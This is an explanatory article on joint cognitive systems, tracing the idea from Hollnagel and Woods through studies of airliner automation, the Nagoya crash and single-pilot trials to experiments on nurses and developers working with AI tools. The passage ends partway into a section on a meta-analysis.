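# Joint cognitive systems: treating humans and machines as one cognitive unit

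## What a joint cognitive system is, and the argument for it

A joint cognitive system is a set of people and machines that researchers study as one unit doing cognitive work, such as monitoring, diagnosing and deciding in a cockpit, control room or hospital ward. The idea belongs to cognitive systems engineering, a field that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods founded in the early 1980s. Its central claim is that researchers need to measure joint performance, meaning how well person and machine do the task together, because they can't work it out from how well each does it alone.

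Spell-checking is an everyday example. In a study from the early 2000s reported by CBS News, 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter, half of them using Microsoft Word, which underlined possible errors in colour, and half without the software. Without it, students with high verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, made 5 errors on average and students with lower scores made 12.3, according to Government Technology. With it, the averages were 16 and 17. The high scorers therefore made about three times as many errors with a tool meant to help them find errors, though the exact figures are uncertain because each of the four groups had only about eight students. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, commented, "It's not a software problem, it's a behavior problem." The joint view attributes the problem to the student and the software together,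 because the careless reading appeared only when the software was present.

### Where the idea came from

Hollnagel is a Danish psychologist. Woods is an American psychologist who worked in the mid-1980s at the research centre of Westinghouse, a builder of nuclear reactors. The two have collaborated since 1979, according to *Cognitive systems*, Bade's (2008) review of their books. That same year, operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, misunderstood the state of the plant while part of a reactor core melted.

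Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, describes the research that followed at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Hollnagel and two colleagues had mismatched records about control-room operators: event reports, post-incident interviews and recordings from training simulators. They wanted to give engineers a single, practical framework for turning these records into a general account of what operators must be able to do. Flach (2017), in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, recounts that one of the colleagues, the control engineer Jens Rasmussen, was worried about automation moving people from direct control to supervision. An automatic system would eventually meet a situation its designers had not foreseen, and the supervisor would then have to diagnose the problem and improvise.

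Hollnagel and Woods named the field in a 1983 paper, *Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles*. They gave the full statement in two books, both titled *Joint Cognitive Systems*: a 2005 volume of theory, mainly by Hollnagel, and a 2006 volume of cases, mainly by Woods. The field's name has caused some confusion. Hollnagel, quoted by Flach, points out that it can mean systems engineering done from a cognitive point of view or the engineering of cognitive systems. The founders meant the latter, and by "system" they meant the whole ensemble of people and machines.

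### Three definitions of a cognitive system

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its environment to monitor, plan and modify its actions. It responds both to incoming data and to its own concepts of what is going on. The 2005 book says that a cognitive system draws on experience to change what it does, and that the changes serve "specific anti-entropic ends." In physics, entropy is a measure of disorder, which tends to rise in anything left to itself. Anti-entropic behaviour holds or restores order, as a crew does when it keeps an aircraft at its altitude through turbulence. Hollnagel gives the plainest definition in a short summary of the field, where a cognitive system performs in an orderly manner, which means that it "is able to control what it does."

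These definitions differ somewhat. Woods's requires something inside the system that counts as knowledge of itself, which an observer may have trouble checking. The 2005 definition requires only behaviour that changes with experience and keeps order. The definition based on control is the loosest of the three. A thermostat has no knowledge of itself and learns nothing, but in a thin sense it controls what it does, and Hollnagel includes "certain kinds of machines" without drawing a sharp line. The looser definition lets an analyst describe a nurse, an infusion pump and a whole hospital ward in one vocabulary without first settling whether the pump thinks. Hollnagel acknowledges that he refers to purposes for pragmatic reasons, because it makes sense to describe such systems *as if* they had goals.

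A joint cognitive system is a cognitive system combined with other cognitive systems, or with objects or rules that it uses in its work. According to Baxter's *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011), a person alone is a cognitive system but cannot be a joint one. A person using an artefact is a joint system, and so are two people working together.

A joint cognitive system always works on something, and Woods drew the relation as a triad of agents, artefacts and the external world with its demands and constraints. Sanderson stresses Woods's claim that nobody can understand cognitive work by studying the three separately and combining the results. In the proofreading example, how closely a student reads depends on whether the screen underlines suspect words. The underlining's usefulness depends on which errors the letter contains and whether the student would have caught them anyway. A reading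 score from a session without the software therefore does not carry over to a session with it. This makes research expensive, because the data have to come from qualified people who face realistic demands with the tools they really use. It also makes design awkward, because designers have to build in parts and specify how the parts connect. Harris (2013), in *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations*, calls this "almost a fundamental contradiction" between the holistic analysis and the design process.

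### Cognition as control

If control defines a cognitive system, we can ask how much control the system has at a given moment. The 2005 book argues that people search for and select information, guided by what they already understand of the situation. Their actions then change the situation, and the result changes their understanding. The book rejects the view that the mind takes in information, processes it and emits a response.

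In Hollnagel's contextual control model, this loop can run in four modes. In *scrambled* control, the choice of the next action is close to random, as in panic. In *opportunistic* control, it depends on the most conspicuous feature of the situation. *Tactical* control follows a known procedure or a short plan, and *strategic* control takes account of longer-term goals and side effects. The mode depends largely on how much time there seems to be and how familiar the situation is.

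Without a satellite navigator, for example, a driver in a strange city turns wherever a sign looks promising, which is opportunistic control. With a navigator, the same driver follows a planned route, which is tactical control. If the signal drops at a complicated junction, the driver and device may fall back to nearly scrambled control. The driver's skill has not changed during the journey, so the level of control is a property of the driver and device together.

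Bade explains that an artefact can support control either by extending the operator's own abilities or by standing between the operator and the process and interpreting the process for them. The 2005 book clearly favours the first. An operator who depends on an interpreter may end up knowing the display but little about the process behind it.

Edwin Hutchins's theory of *distributed cognition* similarly widens the unit of analysis. But *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) presents it as a theory of all cognition, wherever it occurs, while Hollnagel and Woods want a unit for designing and evaluating work. Lintern (2007), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, finds another difference: instruments in Hutchins's account stay subordinate to people, whereas Hollnagel and Woods's calling machines "team players" suggests that machines have intentions on a par with human ones. That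 criticism fits their later vocabulary better than Woods's 1985 analysis, in which the human problem solver is in charge.

### The machine expert and its human filter

The 1985 article argues for the joint view by criticizing a kind of design that was then attracting commercial investment. Woods imagines a computer consultant whose builders judge it only by whether its solutions are usually correct. The user starts a session, and the program controls what data the user must supply. The program then outputs a solution, often as a ranking of possible diagnoses. The user may ask for an explanation, which generally amounts to a justification of the answer, and then accepts or overrides the solution.

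Viewed as a joint system, this arrangement leaves the person with the two jobs the builders did not automate, gathering data for the program and filtering out its bad answers. The person becomes an interface between the machine and its environment. When users resisted such programs, designers tended to treat this as a problem of "user acceptance", separate from the program's quality. Woods quotes a pair of designers who suggested letting physicians enter the facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them. He thought resistance was more often a symptom of bad coupling between person and machine.

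Filtering is the harder job. The person is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject what it offers. Woods warned that this could create a responsibility-authority double bind, in which someone is responsible for a decision but has little practical power to change it. Some users will escape by rejecting everything, and will find or create grounds for calling the machine unreliable. Others will stop deciding, because the consequences of wrongly overruling the computer would be too serious for them. A doctor who refers a patient to a human specialist avoids the bind, because responsibility and authority generally pass to the specialist together. The machine consultant in the article is hypothetical, but Woods cites earlier observations of the bind with simpler decision aids and with automation whose designers had neglected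 the operator's new role as supervisor.

Users also need some expertise to recognise a wrong answer, and they maintain that expertise by solving problems, which the program now does for them. Explanations might help users learn, but Woods had heard developers of commercial systems worry that a series of explanations would reveal enough to help competitors. Some also feared that users who became skilled at diagnosis would leave and compete with the company.

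A conscientious user could work out an answer independently and compare it with the machine's. This makes the design *redundant*, because two solvers do the same job. In a *diverse* design, the person and the machine contribute different knowledge or methods, so whatever causes one to fail is less likely to cause the other to fail. Woods objects that builders of machine experts end up with redundant designs without having chosen them. He does not rule out redundancy, which may suit tasks where the problem is that people are inconsistent or forget things.

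Woods's criterion for success is that the person and machine together should perform better than either could alone, so a pair that beats the person but not the machine fails. He expected a system in which a person filters a machine expert's solutions to fail this test, and perhaps to do worse than the machine by itself. Mathematical models of two decision makers in series supported his view, but he had no trial of such a system, and he wrote that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions.

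### Substitution and the alternative to it

The idea of a machine expert rests on what cognitive systems engineers call the substitution assumption, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better and what machines do better, and designers have used such lists to divide up work ever since. The method is sound if the tasks are independent of one another.

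Even the simplest tools usually change the task left to the person, so that it calls on different skills. Harris gives the example of long division. Pencil and paper relieve the person of holding intermediate figures in mind, and performance is then limited by how well the person recalls the procedure and carries it out. The machine expert changes the doctor's work in the same way, on a larger scale. It takes over diagnosis and adds the task of judging someone else's diagnosis, which nobody designed as a job or trained the doctor to do.

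Woods proposed a machine that would inform the person and criticise their plan rather than hand over solutions. He drew on studies of advice to computer users at universities. In the unsatisfactory encounters, the adviser controlled the conversation, asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced an answer, often to a narrower problem than the one the user had. In the better ones, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. A critiquing program would let the person propose a plan, then warn of a missing prerequisite, report a likely side effect or point out overlooked data.

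Woods wanted designers to find the weak point of the existing work before building anything, because which help is useful depends on what is going wrong. For instance, operators in emergencies sometimes fix on one explanation too early, and a machine that announces its own diagnosis might make them consider more possibilities, or fewer. If the problem is that the workplace is dangerous, Woods considered an automatic decision system a reasonable solution. The case for critiquing at this stage was mostly an analogy with human advisers, plus a few early prototypes. Experiments were still needed to test whether critiquing raises joint performance.

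### When does a human check help? An illustration

Some invented numbers make the filter problem concrete. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and a person reviews every answer. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *d* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overturns. Then

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

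The first term counts the right answers that survive review, and the second counts the wrong answers that the person corrects. Suppose the machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the person corrects half of its errors. If the person wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the correct answers, joint accuracy is 0.905, slightly better than the machine alone. If the person wrongly overturns 10 per cent, joint accuracy is 0.86, which is worse than the machine alone.

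Checking raises accuracy only if *f*/*d* is below (1 − *a*)/*a*, a threshold that falls as the machine improves. It is 0.11 for a machine with 90 per cent accuracy and 0.01 for one with 99 per cent. A reviewer who catches half the errors must therefore overturn fewer than about one in 18 correct answers to improve on the weaker machine, and fewer than about one in 200 to improve on the stronger. The reviewer who raised the weaker machine's accuracy to 0.905 would lower the stronger one's from 0.99 to about 0.946.

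The formula also shows the flaw in a conscientious user's strategy of solving every problem afresh. Suppose the user always trusts their own answer over the machine's, is right with probability *h*, and errs independently of the machine. Then *d* equals *h*, *f* equals 1 − *h*, and joint accuracy is exactly *h*, the same as if the user had worked without the machine. A person who is less accurate than the machine can improve on it only by overruling it selectively, which requires some sign of when it is likely to be wrong. A diverse design is attractive because different knowledge could supply that sign.

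Neither *d* nor *f* is a fixed trait of the person. Woods suggested treating the filter as a signal detection problem, in which performance depends on how well the person can tell good solutions from bad and how much evidence they demand before rejecting one. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious but no better at telling good solutions from bad will raise both *d* and *f*. The formula also counts all errors equally, so a review that lowers accuracy may still be worth having if, for example, a missed tumour matters far more than a needless second scan.

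### Two objections to the definition

The definition above is broad enough to cover nearly all human activity: someone cutting paper with scissors is a joint cognitive system, and so is a married couple. Baxter reports that in practice the field studies joint systems with at least one of three features: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable to its users, or events unfold at a pace the user does not set. These criteria exclude scissors but include an airliner, which has all three features. They narrow the field without narrowing the definition. That seems acceptable, since the definition is meant to pick out a unit of study, and "system" in engineering is just as broad a word. But calling something a joint cognitive system is not yet a finding about it, which would require showing that joint performance differs from what one would expect from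 the parts.

The other complaint is that the analyst decides where the system ends. Hollnagel pictured the boundaries around an airliner as the layers of an onion, with the flight deck near the centre and the whole air transport system on the outside. Harris accepts that the choice of boundary depends on the unit one wants to analyse. If so, an investigator could set the boundary wherever it suits them.

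In this approach, the function under study determines the boundary of a joint cognitive system. If the function is to hold one aircraft on its approach path, the system consists of the pilots and the aircraft with its automation, and air traffic control is part of the environment. If the function is to keep two aircraft apart, an account that leaves out the controller can't explain how it succeeds or fails, so the system includes the controller, the radar and both crews. Once the function is fixed, an analyst can draw the boundary in the wrong place, and others can show the mistake.

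Analysts still choose which function to study, however, and they can choose one that serves their own interests. An airline that studies only how its pilots handle the aircraft will tend to find pilot error and will miss the faults in its own rosters and training. Baxter asks analysts to define the boundary clearly and explicitly. They can still choose a convenient function, but readers can then see the choice and dispute it.

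## What studies of cockpits and other workplaces found

Much of the field evidence on joint cognitive systems comes from airliners. In the 1980s manufacturers began to replace cockpit dials with screens and install computers that could fly most of a route. These "glass cockpits" were a good test of the joint view because the crews were experts, the risks were real and simulators could reproduce the work closely.

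### The flight management system and its modes

A flight management system helps pilots plan a route and can then fly it automatically. Nadine Sarter, a researcher in Woods's laboratory at Ohio State University, worked with him to study how pilots use it. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes two ways to instruct the system. Pilots can type a whole flight path into a keyboard unit or use a panel of knobs and buttons to set one target at a time, such as an altitude or a heading.

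A *mode* is a setting that determines which targets the automation follows and how it reaches them. In vertical navigation mode, for instance, the aircraft follows the climb or descent stored in the computer. In level change mode, it goes to the altitude set on the panel. Some modes hold airspeed by adjusting the engines, and others by raising or lowering the nose.

Modes can also change without any action by the pilot. For example, the automation switches mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or when a climb is so steep that the aircraft is losing too much speed. A short text label on the pilots' display then changes. *Mode awareness* means knowing what state the automation is in and what it will do next. Boeing researchers cited in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) said that a typical airliner has about 25 modes. They found that pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes,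 even though a green box appeared around each new label.

### Four studies of pilots

Sarter and Woods first sent questionnaires to 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45 per cent agreed that the system still had modes and features they did not understand. The pilots also described incidents, including 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. Pilots with incidents to report were probably more likely to reply, so the percentage may not hold for the whole airline. The incidents were more useful, and the researchers saw the same difficulties when they watched ten crews train for the aircraft.

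They used these difficulties to design an experiment with 20 pilots, of whom 14 had airline experience on the 737-300 and six were finishing their training. Each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, but more than 14 had trouble with each of seven harder ones.

In one of the harder tasks, the researchers asked pilots before take-off how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, this aircraft's autothrottle, which sets engine power, pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it, and one of the four who did mention it did not know why it mattered. Later the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. A warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument, while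 some symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the main display. One pilot commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Sarter and Woods chose situations they expected to cause trouble, so these figures do not show how often pilots have difficulty on ordinary flights. They also did not test pilots of older aircraft for comparison. Experience did help with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering its targets, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

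The next two studies concerned the Airbus A320, whose automation had more authority and could do more without instructions. In 1997 Sarter and Woods published a collection of surprises reported by A320 pilots and the pilots' accounts of how they monitored the automation. In their later simulation of complete flights, reported in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000), mode errors and surprises still occurred on the newer design. Crews also had more opportunities to intervene too late or to miss the need to intervene at all. The researchers tentatively suggested that the cause was the system's greater autonomy and the tighter links between its parts. If so, more capable automation had shifted the risk from doing the wrong thing towards failing to intervene.

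### How a surprise builds up

An automation surprise happens when automation does something its users did not expect, or fails to do what they expected. One report from the 1993 survey shows how these surprises usually develop. Air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. This made no difference at first. The display showed the point where the descent would start, and the autopilot, autothrottle and vertical navigation mode were all on.

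The crew therefore expected a descent that the computer would not begin, because it had the wrong altitude. The aircraft flew past the point in level flight, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out what was wrong. When they started down, the computer used a descent rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. This set off an air traffic control alert, and the aircraft accelerated to its maximum permitted speed.

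A surprise can also begin when a pilot's input changes the automation's mode as a side effect. Before an A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Within that range, the selection also switched the automation to a mode that set the engines to idle and did not apply the altitude limits in the flight plan, which the crew discovered ten seconds before impact.

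Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that surprises are most likely when automation acts without having just been instructed to, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives them weak feedback. Crews usually notice a surprise from the aircraft's movement rather than from the displays, and by then they may have little time to recover. The interface also demands the most attention when crews are busiest.

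Woods and Sarter call such an event a coordination breakdown. "Pilot error" is a fair name for forgetting to update the cruising altitude, but it leaves out the displays, which gave the crew no clear sign that the old entry would prevent the descent. Designers told the researchers that their systems had "performed as designed", which was often true but also incomplete. Calling the event pilot error leads to reminders and retraining, while calling it a coordination breakdown also leads to changes in the machine. Boeing designers, for instance, proposed a system with only seven modes and labels that describe the flight path, such as "CLIMB".

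The term "coordination breakdown" could become an excuse if analysts applied it to every mishap. A pilot who ignores a clear warning has made an error in the ordinary sense. Analysts should use the term only if they can say what information or action was missing between the crew and the machine.

### The crash at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying by hand on the approach to Nagoya, Japan. According to Japanese investigators, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which selects the mode for abandoning a landing, at about 1,000 feet. Engine power rose and the aircraft levelled off. The captain noticed and told him to cancel the mode, but it stayed on. The crew then engaged the autopilot, perhaps hoping it would return them to the descent path.

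In go-around mode, however, the autopilot was set to climb. The first officer pushed the control column forward to descend, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal tail. The autopilot responded by tilting the stabiliser, the much larger front part of the tail, to raise the nose. The two inputs largely offset each other for a time, and the aircraft kept descending. After the crew disconnected the autopilot, the stabiliser stayed close to its nose-up limit. Automatic stall protection then added power, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and abandoned the landing, but the aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

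The first officer started the go-around by hitting the lever, and it continued because the crew did not cancel the mode. The pilots' actions alone do not explain why pushing the nose down left the aircraft set to pitch up. The autopilot moved the stabiliser because its function in that mode was to climb, but its behaviour alone does not explain why anyone wanted to descend. The two together explain how the danger grew. The harder the first officer pushed, the more the autopilot tilted the stabiliser against him, and the resulting balance hid how far out of trim the aircraft was. The US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Rosenkrans, cited "conflicting actions taken by the flight crew and the airplane's autopilot".

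The joint account also suggests a specific repair, which is to make the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushes hard enough on the column. Airbus had already offered this modification, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft. Better training might have saved the flight too. The crew knew at first which mode they were in, so a clearer mode label would probably not have been enough.

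### Hindsight and the safety record

Accident and incident reports show how a breakdown can happen among qualified people with lives at stake, conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. They don't show how often such breakdowns happen, because investigators study the cases that ended badly and nobody counts the flights on which a crew misses a mode change without consequence.

Reviewers know how the accident ended, which makes the decisive clue look obvious. Woods and Sarter warn against asking how a crew could have missed it. Their own approach has a similar weakness, because an analyst who knows that an aircraft crashed can nearly always find some flaw in how the crew and machine worked together. Simulator studies help because the researchers decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

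Airline flying became far safer over the decades in which this automation spread. Woods and Sarter credited the new technology with safety and economic benefits, though better engines, collision warnings and training make its share hard to isolate. They said that accidents that develop through a series of such breakdowns were relatively rare, and that most surprises in service had no significant consequences. They were concerned that these accidents made up a significant part of the remaining risk, but said that only future data would show whether that part was growing. The studies therefore support improving cockpit automation rather than removing it.

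### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed having one pilot fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps. The proposal is a good test of the substitution assumption because it depends on automation and new procedures replacing what the second pilot does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether such flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty.

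*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports on nine two-pilot crews who flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. In one, a passenger fell ill near Lisbon and gradually worsened. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed over the North Atlantic. One pilot left the cockpit before the trouble started. When called back, that pilot could not help until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for the grogginess that follows sleep.

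The lone pilots rated mental demand on a scale from 0 to 10, with a median of 3.0 in the medical case and 7.9 in the hydraulic one. All nine carried out the checklist actions for the hydraulic failure correctly, and crews praised the A350's displays and robust autopilot. The automation seemed able to support one pilot through a well-defined procedure.

Choosing where to land was harder. In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot picked an airport before the other pilot had resumed duty, and in four of those the crew later changed the choice. One pilot headed for Lisbon after missing a notice that the airport had closed, and realised the mistake only while explaining the situation to the returning captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed when this triggered a second warning.

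Removing the second pilot also created new work. The lone pilot had to decide whether a problem justified waking a colleague, and some pilots said they would have waited longer on a real flight. Afterwards the two had to rebuild a shared understanding of events only one of them had seen. This counts against the substitution assumption. But the resting pilots did not actually sleep. The researchers also ran no comparison flights with both pilots on duty throughout, so they could not measure how many errors a second pilot would have prevented.

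*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) summarises a separate A320 study of fatigue and waking. Crews said they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest, but the researchers detected no effect of grogginess on performance.

According to the magazine FLYER, the research consortium concluded in June 2025 that it could not currently show that flights with one pilot resting would be equally safe. It reached a similar conclusion about flying a whole route with one pilot in today's cockpits. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA would need further research and new technology before recommending single-pilot operations. The size of any added risk remains unknown, but this standard requires supporters of smaller crews to show that safety would not fall.

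### From counting errors to resilience

The second pilot's value is easy to miss in accident statistics, which leave out the flights that people saved. Analysts list human performance as a contributor to about 70 to 75 per cent of aviation mishaps, and some people conclude that safety requires less human involvement. Woods and Sarter heard from pilots and training managers about the cautions, recipes and restrictions they used to get around awkward automation. They concluded that human skill was the reason the automation's flaws caused so few accidents.

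This thinking led to resilience engineering, the study of how systems cope with events nobody planned for. Hollnagel and Woods helped found the field in the 2000s. Its researchers ask how people normally keep a difficult operation safe, what spare time and knowledge they draw on, and when these run out.

In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) describe a 1996 study by Richard Cook and Woods of a new patient monitor in heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, technicians had to connect and label the sensors, reset them to zero and open a particular window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to recreate it before each operation. A manager who saw only that screen could reasonably have thought the monitor worked well as delivered.

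Woods and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, described a sequence that often follows the introduction of new technology. The technology provides a new capability, so other people demand more. It also adds complexity, which workers handle with workarounds. Because the workarounds succeed, people at a distance see a system that runs smoothly. Eventually a situation arises that the workarounds do not cover, and those people blame the resulting failure on human error.

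John Allspaw, a consultant on software failures, applied the sequence to AI coding tools in *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (2026), using a hypothetical example that he meant to be plausible. Developers produce code faster, and their employers come to expect the higher output. They now have to review code they did not write, so the developers invent private rules, such as never letting the tool change the login system. As the volume grows, their reviews become shallower. A security flaw gets through, and managers say the developer should have caught it.

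The operating-theatre study supports the middle of the sequence, where workers' effort hides a tool's complexity. The whole sequence is harder to test, because after almost any failure an investigator can find a workaround and someone who blamed a worker. To test it, researchers would need to record workarounds and rising demands before any failure, and include workplaces that had no failure.

### The ironies of automation and of human factors

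Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, had identified much of this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She used "irony" to mean a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve. The more advanced an automatic system is, the more crucial the operator's remaining contribution becomes. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they do not know how to automate. They also install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it works properly.

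Hollnagel and Dekker argue that human factors, the field that fits work and equipment to people, repeats these ironies. Its practitioners treat variation in how people work as a defect, and try to reduce it through training, procedures, design and automation. But none of these can cover every situation, so they work only because people adapt them. Practitioners therefore assume that workers will both follow instructions closely and improvise whenever the instructions fail.

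The criticism also applies to Sarter and Woods, who recommended more training along with better displays. But training can also widen what people can do. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves criticise the lack of training before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know about software that could force the nose down. Their argument is more convincing against rules meant to make everyone act alike than against training.

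Even then, it can be hard to tell whether breaking a rule is a useful adaptation. In 11 of the 18 A350 runs, the returning pilot began to help before the 15 minutes were up. Several pilots called the fixed wait artificial, and the early help relieved a busy colleague. But these pilots had been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar, and the rule was meant for someone who had just woken up.

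## What experiments with people and AI together found

Studies of pilots show how people and automation make errors together, but they rarely show how the same people would have done without the machine. To find out, researchers have to measure people alone, the machine alone and the two combined. Woods's 1985 criterion was that the pair should do better than either could alone. Researchers now call this *complementarity*, and Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) define it in nearly the same terms in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*.

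### An early test with an expert system

Woods had no trial to support his prediction that people would be poor at filtering a machine expert's answers. Two years later, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) supplied some evidence in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*. They studied technicians who diagnosed faults with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. The program led the session and the technicians collected the data, as with the machine consultant Woods had imagined.

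*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) reports that this arrangement was very brittle when complications arose. A user might meet a situation the program did not cover, make a mistake in following an instruction or run into a bug. Someone then had to notice that the session had gone off track and bring it back. But any reasoning the user did about the fault had to happen separately, in parallel with the questions and answers.

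Woods and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment that suggests why passive users recover badly. People assembling an electrical circuit made more mistakes when they had only a list of steps than when the instructions also explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function. Someone who knows what a step is for is more likely to notice when it has failed.

Expert systems of this kind are now part of AI's history, but many newer tools also propose an answer and leave a person to judge it.

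### Nurses with good and bad predictions

In June 2025 Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods, all of Ohio State University, published a much larger experiment in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. The 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses who took part played the role of nurses monitoring patients remotely, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases, with a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

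The display had four versions. One had no AI, one added the predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, one added annotations highlighting the data that the algorithm treated as relevant, and one added both.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to those who did not. The researchers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants performed 53 to 67 per cent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI. With the most misleading predictions, they performed 96 to 120 per cent worse.

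The researchers express the change in concern as a percentage of the gap between unaided participants' average ratings for emergencies and non-emergencies, so a loss of 100 per cent does not mean that every answer was wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that unaided participants gave emergency patients an average of 7 and the others an average of 4. An AI prediction that lowered a participant's concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 4 would cause a loss of 100 per cent, leaving the participant no more worried than unaided participants were, on average, about a non-emergency patient. A loss of 120 per cent would lower the rating to 3.4, and a gain of 60 per cent would raise it to 8.8.

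An average could hide these losses. If a tool performed at its best on nine patients in ten and at its worst on the tenth, the average gain would be about 43 per cent, using the middle of each range. Yet one patient in ten would have been better off with a nurse who had no AI.

### Why the strengths did not combine

Neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better in every case. The algorithm struggled with some cases that the nurses handled easily without it, so the two looked complementary. But in those cases, the algorithm's misleading predictions led the nurses to misjudge patients they would otherwise have judged correctly.

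The joint-accuracy formula implies that the participants needed some sign of when the algorithm was wrong. According to AI Frontiers, further analysis suggested that they did not reliably recognise which predictions were right. The researchers think the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient in the first place, rather than making them try less hard or consciously leave the work to the AI. This is harder to establish from ratings than the loss itself, but it would explain why knowledge the participants clearly had did not protect them.

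People can also misjudge how a tool affects their work. In a July 2025 study by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20 per cent faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' mistaken belief is still a reason to measure performance rather than ask users about it.

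Adding annotations made no significant difference, even where the data did not support the prediction. The annotations highlighted data that participants could compare with the prediction, which might have given them the missing sign. But the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that any effect of the annotations was "roundly overwhelmed by the presence of that indicator."

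Annotations on their own had a similar effect, but with smaller gains and losses. This display is closer to the informing role that Woods favoured for machines in 1985, but it still misled people when it drew attention to the wrong data. The experiment did not test his other proposal, a program that critiques the person's own plan.

The red bar is only one kind of explanation, so testing it can't show whether explanations help in general. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reviews a wider set of studies and similarly argues that explanations do not reliably help users tell when a system will succeed or fail, and that they can lead people to rely on it too much or too little.

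### Joint Activity Testing

The nurse experiment used Joint Activity Testing, a method the Ohio State researchers have been developing since 2020. It measures how people perform with a tool on increasingly challenging cases, including ones where the tool does well, is mediocre or does badly. Most of the earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants.

The researchers propose three rules for evaluating AI before anyone relies on it in safety-critical work:

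- Test the AI together with the people who will use it.
- Include cases where it excels, struggles and fails, and look at the results for each separately.
- Do not rely on patching the faults that testing reveals. Tests always miss some faults and a patch can add new ones, so evaluators should concentrate on whether users can recognise a failure and recover from it.

Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) presents the first two as minimum requirements. Both follow from the experiment, because testing the algorithm alone would have missed the harm it did to participants' judgement, and averaging the results would have obscured it. The third draws on the researchers' wider experience with complex systems. The researchers also call joint testing the only reliable way at present to predict how people and AI will perform in the real world. The experiment does not establish this,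 because they did not check the prediction against the same tool's use on a ward. Joint testing is also slow and expensive, and it requires expertise that many buyers of AI lack.

Most participants were students, who took part through a course activity. The researchers allowed for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether qualified staff would be better at resisting a bad prediction. The researchers also chose the cases to vary the algorithm's accuracy, so the percentages show how much a good or bad prediction can matter, but not the average effect on a ward, where misleading predictions may be rare or common.

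### What a hundred experiments found

To see whether the nurses' difficulty is typical, we need many experiments with different tasks and tools. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 of them in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of earlier research. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, which put results from different tasks on a common scale. The researchers limited their search to work published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract reposted by The Living Library.

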